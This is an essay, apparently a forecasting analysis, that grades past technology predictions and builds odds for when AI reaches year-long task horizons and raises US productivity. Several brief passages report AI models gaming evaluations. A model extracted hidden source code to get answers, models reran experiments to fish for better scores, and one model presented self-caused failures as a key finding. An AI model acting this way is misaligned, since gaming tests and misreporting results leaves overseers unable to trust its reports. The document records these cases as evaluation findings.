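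*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a smaller forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is also unresolved. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. To count, an AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

### How much these scores can prove

Nearly all of these forecasts were too low because language models improved quickly after 2022, so the forecasts are closer to one or two independent tests than to twenty. Most were also about benchmarks, which companies train their models to do well on, so scores may rise faster than ability at ordinary work.

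The forecasters chose to take part, and the organisers decided what to ask. Most of the AI Digest volunteers followed an organisation that writes about rapid AI progress. *AI 2027* graded its own forecasts, but published the figures so that others could check them.

A question's wording can also make a survey result misleading. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist could be certain that this share will be 23% and still think rapid progress almost impossible.

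Short-term accuracy has so far revealed little about who is right in the long term, and this is the most serious weakness of the scored forecasts. A person can predict next year's benchmark results correctly and still misjudge how much they matter. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

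### Driverless cars

Companies have been promising driverless cars for long enough that many of their dates have passed.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use them within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are driverless by 2021 | Almost none were |
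| 2016 | Ford | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

The early dates failed largely because the cars couldn't yet drive well enough, not because customers or regulators held back a finished product. By late 2026, Waymo's cars could drive well enough. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that they gave more than half a million rides a week and that, by Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless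 freeway rides across the country.

Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, when Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week. If the market has stayed about the same size, half a million rides a week is a little under 1%. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would need about an eightfold rise in a year. Mayland doubled the 2024 share every year, which gave 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Doubling implies about 1.1% at the end of 2026, so his forecast is nearly on track. He had allowed for the time needed to build cars and win approval city by city, and thought many experts had assumed that driverless cars would spread as fast as AI improved.

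### Radiologists and other workers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026. According to Deena Mousa's article in Works in Progress, hospitals use hundreds of AI products that read scans, yet American training programmes offered a record number of radiology posts in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was almost 50% higher than in 2015.

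Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair clarification of the technical forecast, since AI does match specialists on many narrow tests. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, who also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result. A country that had stopped training them in 2016 would now have a severe shortage.

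Forecasts for jobs as a whole are harder to score. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was about 4.2% then and 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Reaching 10% would take about ten million more people out of work. The forecast hasn't failed, because its five years end in 2030, but more than one year has passed with no sign of the rise.

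Some people have probably lost their jobs because of AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This is a poor measure because it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway and miss companies that stopped hiring without announcing it. At the 15 top technology companies, the share of new hires with a year's experience or less fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% in late 2025. Panelists attributed this partly to AI and partly to the wider economy. Building data centres has also created work, and Goldman Sachs estimates that related construction employment is 319,000 jobs above its trend.

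LEAP's median expert made a much milder forecast than Amodei, predicting that white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The 2026 figures don't contradict LEAP's forecast.

### Do abilities arrive early and effects late?

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Much of the record since 2022 fits this pattern. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and it won one. Unemployment, however, was lower in late 2026 than when Amodei warned about it.

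But the forecasts of ability that proved too low came mostly from superforecasters and expert panels, while the forecasts of effects that proved too high came mostly from company leaders and inventors, who were often selling the technology. Company leaders have done better on ability, as Hassabis did on mathematics. Expert panels haven't consistently expected effects too soon. Their jobs forecast looks reasonable so far, though their forecast for driverless cars looks too high. A fair test would ask the same people about both ability and effects, as the AI Digest survey did. Its volunteers were roughly right about benchmarks, overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue.

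Revenue is the main exception to the pattern, and it has continued to grow quickly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, the leading AI company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, which is $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue had therefore passed the scenario's year-end figure by September, even though the scenario's authors judged overall progress to be slower than it depicts.

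Sales can grow this fast because a customer needs only an account and a way to pay. A driverless taxi service needs cars, depots and a permit for each city, and a hospital that wants fewer radiologists has to reorganise its work and settle who is liable for mistakes. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain or how many people they stop employing. Anthropic's $68 billion in revenue comes from around the world and equals about 0.2% of American economic output, so it could double several times before it clearly affected national statistics on jobs or growth.

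## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table puts the eight cases side by side. Four of them take two rows because they include forecasts that missed in different ways.

| Forecaster | Target | Horizon | Error | Main cause | Who gained from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | American oil production | 10–15 years to the peak, decades of decline after it | Peak year right, later production far too low | New drilling methods | Nobody obvious |
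| Ehrlich, 1968 | Famine deaths in the 1970s | 2–11 years | About 100 times too high | Higher-yielding wheat | The author and his cause |
| IAEA, 1975 | World nuclear capacity | 25 years | Ten times too high | Slower growth in demand, rising costs | Nuclear agencies and builders |
| IEA, 2010s | Yearly solar installations | Decades | Far too low | Assumed almost no growth while costs fell | Nobody obvious |
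| ERDA, 1976 | Fusion demonstration plant | 14–29 years | Too early | Missing money, unsolved physics | Fusion laboratories |
| Railway planners | Construction cost | Several years | Costs 39% over estimate on average | Optimism, deliberate underestimates, approval of the lowest estimates | Project promoters |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Computing's share of American electricity | 10 years | Many times too high | Guesses in place of measurements | Coal companies |
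| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | End of unused high-quality text | 4 years | Too early | Better filtering, new sources | Nobody obvious |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any job | 20 years | Too early | No measure of the distance left | AI researchers, perhaps |
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable computation for transformative AI | About 30 years | Growth rate too low, date still open | Underestimated algorithmic progress | Nobody obvious |
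| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI test results | Up to 3 years | Too low | Unexpectedly fast progress in language models | Nobody obvious |
| Car companies, 2012–2019 | Driverless cars in wide use | 1–5 years | Too early | Cars couldn't yet drive well enough | The companies |

Seven of the twelve forecasts were too high or gave too early a date, and the other five were too low. Adjusting every long-range forecast in the same direction would therefore make many of them worse. People usually explain such misses by saying that forecasters extended a trend that was about to end, ignored substitution, or predicted what suited their employers. Each of these explanations fits only some of the cases.

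### Which trends last

The nuclear forecasters of 1975 assumed that electricity demand would keep growing much as it had, but growth slowed. The solar outlooks failed because the IEA didn't extend a trend that went on for years. A rule against extrapolation would have helped with the nuclear forecast and hurt the solar outlooks.

A forecaster couldn't have told nuclear and solar power apart by early growth alone. Nuclear capacity grew by about 36% a year in the early 1970s, and yearly solar installations grew by about 35% a year between 2018 and 2024. But falling costs kept bringing in new buyers for solar panels, while reactors mostly became more expensive. Even solar growth has to slow eventually, because at 35% a year, installations would pass 6,000 gigawatts a year in 2032, nearly twice the capacity of all the world's power plants in 2000.

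A trend in a total is especially likely to break when it combines two opposing trends, as the flat electricity use of data centres did in the 2010s. Forecasting the parts separately at least shows which forecast was wrong, as it did with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

Some trends last because people work to keep them going. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the American semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as part of its official plan. Each generation of chips also earned money that could help pay for the next. Fusion experiments produced nothing to sell, so progress stalled when the next step needed a far larger machine.

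Computing may have given people too much faith in extrapolation. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the historical pace of change would have expected far more progress in materials, transport, medicines and daily life than occurred. Electronics was the one large exception.

### Substitution can hurt either side

Substitution explains the depletion errors well. Drillers found ways to reach oil that Hubbert had left out, packaging companies replaced tin, and AI developers got more from ordinary web text. Substitution also explains part of Cotra's error, since better algorithms replace computation. It doesn't explain why railways cost more than planned or why superforecasters expected low test scores.

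Substitution can also make an optimistic forecast wrong. Forecasters in the 1970s expected expensive oil to increase demand for nuclear reactors, but it led people to use less energy as well. Those savings undermined both predictions that oil would run out and hopes of selling reactors to replace it.

Substitutes make forecasts too pessimistic when they predict a shortage of one input, and too optimistic when they predict that one technology will win. A fusion plant that opens in the 2030s will have to compete with solar panels far cheaper than anything ERDA's planners had to consider in 1976, so fusion could work and still supply little of the world's electricity.

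### Who gained, and what that proves

Forecasts by promoters fit the incentive explanation best. Nuclear agencies, fusion officials, railway planners and car companies all erred in the direction that helped them. But only the railway case includes direct evidence of motive, because planners admitted in interviews that they had changed figures to win approval.

In the other cases, the evidence shows only that the forecasters had an interest and that their forecasts favored it. Some of the evidence suggests that self-interest wasn't the cause. An oil-industry body also forecast high energy demand, and the Department of Energy opposed a fusion bill that would have brought it more money. Mills's link to coal companies doesn't show that he knew his numbers were wrong.

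A run of errors in one direction is weak evidence of a motive. The IEA had no obvious reason to want low solar figures, and its model's assumptions are enough to explain the error. An official agency might fear looking foolish over a bold forecast more than being too low, but this is speculation. The superforecasters also gave low odds to all four AI results described earlier, even though the organisers rewarded them for accuracy.

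People who raise alarms gain attention if they are believed, but Ehrlich also bet his own money on rising metal prices, so he probably meant what he wrote. Unlike other forecasts, a failed alarm can be defended on the grounds that people acted on it. The consultant John Vanston writes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail to come true for this reason. This happened to some extent with the ozone layer. But a forecaster who wants to use this defence should say beforehand what action would prevent the harm, because otherwise no outcome could count against the warning.

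The lack of a penalty for being wrong may matter as much as rewards for bias. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear in most of the long-range exercises he examined. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent ones had gone back to check the results. The programmer Dan Luu scored a number of futurists and found that those with poor records seldom seriously reviewed their past errors. They also tended to apply one big idea to every subject, and did badly whether or not the idea was right.

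### Famous failures are a biased sample

Most of the forecasts in the table are well known because they missed by a lot or started an argument. Suppose a hundred people estimate some quantity, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The highest estimate will usually be five or six times too high. Someone who hears only about that estimate will think the whole group estimated badly.

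People tend to forget accurate forecasts that were dull. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4% of the true figure, but Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine are much better known. Muehlhauser notes that believers in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that came true, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. We can't tell from either list how often forecasts succeed.

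Several researchers have tried to answer that by scoring whole collections of forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade that list.

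Two larger studies come from one team of analysts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered only technology. A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered forecasts of ten years or more and added population, economics, energy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored predictions of military technology.

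| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Experts' average grade is "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Happens close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
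| Mullins | Many subjects, 10 years or more ahead | The same | About 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology in 2020 | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the success rates differ so much

Fye's team and Mullins both allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000, including one novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them judging each one. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested system, had one on sale or was using one experimentally.

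That rule is much more lenient. It doesn't require wide use, and it doesn't penalize forecasts that are too late. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, but it would fail the 30% rule, which required the weapon to appear between 2013 and 2027. They also report a figure of 89%, which counts any prediction that pointed to a promising area of research, even if nobody had built the system. They were strict in one respect, since they removed the forecasters' caveats and scored "X may be possible" as "X will exist". None of these figures counts important technologies that nobody predicted.

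Success rates also varied by source. In Mullins's study, 68% of the forecasts in one NASA document succeeded, compared with 16% of those in a 1964 report from the research institute RAND. Differences in sources may explain why Mullins found no decline in success over longer time horizons, with rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, while Fye's team found a steep decline. The widening margin for error can't explain the difference, since both studies used it.

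Mullins's results don't support her conclusion that every method beat random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Expert judgment succeeded only 17% of the time, and her test could show that a method was worse than guessing but not that it was better. Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the study, doesn't find the 21% figure convincing. Forecasts from numerical trends did much better, at 49%, but they came from only three documents, one of them about the growth of cities, so part of their advantage may come from the subjects they covered rather than the method.

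Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, however, experts were worse at predicting whether something would happen. Only about a third of the events they predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND report, so this result mostly reflects the performance of one group in 1964.

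Both studies also report that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. This would be an important result for AI timelines if it were sound, but the error in a forecast date can be measured only after the event has happened. Mullins could calculate this error for 236 of 423 forecasts, so her comparison leaves out the other 187. If a predicted event still hasn't happened, the forecast was certainly too early, so forecasts were probably too early more often than they were too late.

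### Computing was easier to predict

In three of the studies, forecasts were more accurate for some subjects than for others. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions in computing and communications came true, but no more than half did in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye's team also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better. Albright suggests that the computing predictions did well because computing's rising performance and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

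A steady trend may not show which device will continue it. In an article for War on the Rocks, Kott presents a measure of the performance of direct-fire weapons, which shoot at targets in view, that has risen regularly for 700 years. Yet predictions about particular weapons of this kind had the lowest average score in his study with Perconti, 0.50. The trend continues because new weapons replace old ones, and forecasts about a particular design fail for the same reason.

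The good record of computing forecasts shouldn't give much confidence in old dates for human-level AI. Kahn and Wiener's best predictions included wide business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. These needed cheaper and better equipment, whereas Simon's forecast needed discoveries that nobody knew how to make.

Forecasts of technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Wise found this in predictions Americans made before 1940, and found that expertise in a subject didn't help. In Mullins's study, 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of forecasts about technology.

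### What a success rate means

We learn little from a success rate unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Suppose two people each predict that ten independent events will happen. Informed people give each of the first person's events a 5% chance, and three happen. They give each of the second person's events a 95% chance, and seven happen. The first person did remarkably well and the second remarkably badly, even though their success rates are 30% and 70%. If the informed people were right about the odds, a result at least this extreme would have only about a 1% chance in each case.

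Hardly any of the old collections include odds. Kahn and Wiener came closest, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions on their list. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour. From this, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they must have given everything on the first list more than an 83% chance. If they gave each prediction 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. On this reading, they were overconfident, although their success rate was respectable for such a bold list.

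Researchers can try to judge a prediction's difficulty afterwards. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty on five levels, from already generally known to not suggested by any existing trend. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and far from obvious, and thought many of Heinlein's successes were too easy to count for much.

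These ratings depend on hindsight. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, often laughed at an old claim before realising that it had come true under another name. Forecasters who grade themselves are even more tempted to be generous. The futurist's blog Hinesight reports that its author and his colleagues rated their own predictions 67% accurate and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Both figures are well above what Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener. Luu thinks the record of futurists is poor, while Karnofsky calls it fine. Without odds from when the forecasts were made, neither can show how much better the futurists did than an informed reader at the time.

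## Building a calibrated AI forecast from these lessons

A new AI forecast can include odds from the start, unlike most old technology forecasts. METR's latest measurements suggest about even odds that, by early 2029, an AI model will be able to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working year. A large effect on the American economy should take longer, with even odds of one by about 2036.

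### Two targets and their conditions

The forecast needs to predict separately when AI gains an ability and when that ability changes how people work, because years can pass between the two. Geoffrey Hinton overlooked this gap when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

The first target is a public AI model with a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year. The second is two consecutive years in which American output per hour worked grows by at least 4%. That rate is about twice the average since the Second World War, and requiring two years makes it less likely that a rebound from a recession will count. The economic effect dates from the first of the two years.

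Both targets depend on companies continuing to spend heavily on AI and on nobody stopping them from training new models. The fusion planners of 1976 made the mistake of giving a date for each budget without giving the odds of getting the money. The odds here therefore include the chance that funding collapses or a long pause begins.

### From 27 hours to a working year

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The number of doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours is

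log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the doublings would take 22 months and end in autumn 2028. If each takes seven months, as METR first measured, they would take 43 months and end in mid-2030.

Other estimates fall between these rates. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating the 2025 rate gives early 2029. METR's figures give a similar rate over a longer period. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months. This is only a rough check because METR used different tasks at the two dates.

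### Errors in the starting point

METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis treating task lengths as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less reliable. An error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

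A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. A 10% error in the doubling time moves it by two to four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a "work week" for the best models. Using that figure instead of 27 hours moves the date by only two months.

Cheating could cause larger errors for some models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

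Extending the line also has a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so exponential growth in hours needn't mean exponential growth in ability. Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length above 30 minutes, which offers some reassurance, but those data can't show whether the pattern continues to 2,000 hours.

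### Five possible growth rates

A change in the trend matters more than any of these measurement errors, since returning to a seven-month doubling time would add 21 months. It would be tempting to set a ceiling based on the supply of text or electricity, but Hubbert's ceiling for American oil failed because drillers found ways around it. Assuming that growth must keep speeding up would repeat von Foerster's mistake about population. It is safer to spread the odds over several growth rates:

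| Growth in the time horizon | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches 2,000 hours | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 hours | Spring 2028 | 20% |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 270 hours | Autumn 2028 | 25% |
| Doubles every 4.4 months, as in 2025 | 175 hours | Early 2029 | 20% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 90 hours | Mid-2030 | 20% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 55 hours | Early 2033 | 15% |

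These odds are judgments. The first three rows total 65% because forecasters since 2022 have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. The other two total 35% because fast growth can end abruptly, as it did for nuclear power in the 1970s. The last row allows for a long pause, a loss of funding or a severe electricity shortage. Together, the rows give a 45% chance of reaching 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2030.

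METR may never be able to measure such a horizon directly, because a professional would need a year to attempt a single task. Forecasters should therefore agree on a substitute in advance, such as whether a model can rebuild, from a written specification alone, software that took one person a year to write.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily be able to do a person's job for a year. METR warns that its time estimates are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need. Its tasks also have clear instructions and mostly don't involve other people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, but many jobs consist largely of short tasks. AI could take over much of an accountant's work long before its horizon reached 2,000 hours, and still fail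 at a one-hour negotiation.

AI models also do worse when a task requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results.

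In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI researchers Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models can do original research. They gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, or 15% after correcting for how much its approach slowed training. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, which Fable described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

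The test is hard because Epoch AI chose a successful human paper. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match it with the same resources. But two newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper didn't match it either, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on ordinary office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October the best models averaged 65% of the standard for human employees, so a person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it in one try.

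A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's models improved quickly and the other's didn't improve. Fable's remaining 18 points may also be the hardest to gain.

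### Reliability on ordinary work

A company can't hand work to a model that fails half the time unless the results are cheap to check. Suppose a model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, though for some models the gap is wider. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on 400-hour tasks, 95% of the time on 66-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of just under ten hours. The last figure is especially uncertain, because METR would need many more tasks to measure such high success rates.

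The gap between test tasks and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, Naam's estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. But Naam's estimate comes from a general index of AI ability and looks too high. A fifth of METR's 27 hours is 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the real gap smaller.

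Railway planners' forecasts show why a forecaster should allow for the incentives of whoever supplies the numbers. AI companies usually gain by making their models look capable, so internal figures as unflattering as a 12-minute horizon deserve some trust. A company might understate its models' abilities to look less dangerous to regulators, but publishing a figure that low would sacrifice much of the benefit of looking capable.

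If the 27-fold gap remained, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could do about 15 hours of ordinary work at 80% success. From there, it would take five months to reach a full working week at the fast doubling rate, or about two years to reach a month of work at the slow rate. The slow rate may be more realistic because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark estimates.

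Driverless cars took at least eight years to go from testing to public rides, which suggests this step could take much longer. But most office mistakes are easier to correct than a car crash, so five years is a reasonable long estimate.

### Construction, regulation and adoption

Construction can overlap with the earlier steps. Most data centres now being built should be ready before AI models are reliable enough to fill them with paid work, even if construction runs as late as it does for ordinary British buildings. Construction adds time only in the long case, where grid connections or new power plants delay the computers needed to run AI widely.

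Most office software needs no permit, so regulation may cause little delay in jobs such as programming and marketing. Driverless taxis need approval in each place they operate and can lose it, as Waymo's cars did on California's freeways. Rules in medicine, law and finance could similarly slow adoption.

Adoption is the hardest step to estimate. American factories didn't get most of their power from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations opened, partly because they had to rearrange their buildings and machines. Personal computers took less time. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, 14 years after IBM introduced its first PC. The leading AI companies' revenue has multiplied within a single year, but buying AI is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

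| Step | Short delay | Middle delay | Long delay | Main reference class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 years | 2 years | 5 years | Driverless cars |
| Construction | 0 | 0 | 1 year | British buildings |
| Regulation | 0 | 0.5 years | 2 years | Driverless taxi permits |
| Adoption | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 10 years | Personal computers, electric motors |
| Total | 2 years | 7 years | 18 years | |

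The middle adoption delay puts the effect in 2036, about 14 years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers took about as long. Adding up each column assumes that the delays tend to be short or long together, which is plausible because reliable AI would be easier to approve and adopt. If the delays were independent, four short ones would be unlikely, and the range should be narrower.

Reasonable odds are 25% for the short delay, 40% for the middle one and 20% for the long one. The other 15% is the chance that AI never raises productivity growth to 4% for two years, which could happen if its benefits are spread over decades or are too small, as Daron Acemoglu's estimate implies.

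### The date of an economic effect

The forecast combines each growth rate for the time horizon with each delay. For example, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 2,000 hours in autumn 2028, and the middle delay would then put the economic effect in autumn 2035. The chance of this combination is 25% × 40%, or 10%. Adding up all the combinations gives an 11% chance of the effect by the end of 2030, 43% by the end of 2035 and 65% by the end of 2040. The cumulative chance passes 50% in 2036.

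Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, the input to her model that turned out to be furthest off. Forecasters now study the time horizon closely, but changing its doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months moves the date of the economic effect by less than two years. Replacing the short adoption delay with the long one moves it by 16 years. More research on how companies adopt AI would therefore improve this forecast more than another estimate of the doubling time.

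### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The AI Futures Project thinks past trends will soon stop being a useful guide. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

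They now expect AI systems that do research better than any human team in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They extended different trends and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027.

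The strongest reason to think the central forecast is too slow is that AI could take over most of the work of improving itself, which no earlier technology could do. There are partial precedents in computing and population growth. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and performance grew roughly exponentially, but no faster. Population growth also fed on itself for centuries before it slowed. Neither case is similar enough to AI to rule out a much faster takeoff.

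Some of the speed-up is probably already in the forecast. Doubling the old rate of progress would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.5 months, almost exactly what METR now measures. Treating the faster trend and the acceleration at Anthropic as separate reasons for an early date could therefore count the same evidence twice. Only a further speed-up would bring the date forward. The evidence for the current speed-up depends on data from one company, which had recently sold shares to the public, and METR had to redact much of its report.

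Epoch AI's research test suggests that AI can't yet do all the work of research alone. But it can still speed up research by doing the programming while people choose the ideas, so the test doesn't refute METR's estimate.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will do more to determine how quickly it has effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this must end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

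The record of radiology and driverless cars supports forecasts of slow AI adoption. The best counterargument is that new companies don't have to reorganise. A firm that uses AI from its first day can take customers from older rivals, and the growth of AI revenue shows that customers will pay quickly for something useful. Even so, new firms would need years to become a large part of the American economy.

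Kapoor and his co-authors give no date for 4% productivity growth. Someone who agreed with them might give the short delay a 5% chance, the middle one 40% and the long one 40%. The table compares these odds with the central forecast and two versions of the case for rapid AI research. In both versions, AI reaches 2,000 hours by the start of 2028. One keeps the central forecast's odds for later delays, and the other gives the short delay 60%, the middle one 20% and the long one 10%.

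| View | Effect by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 11% | 43% | 65% | 2036 |
| Fast AI research, usual delays | 25% | 65% | 65% | 2035 |
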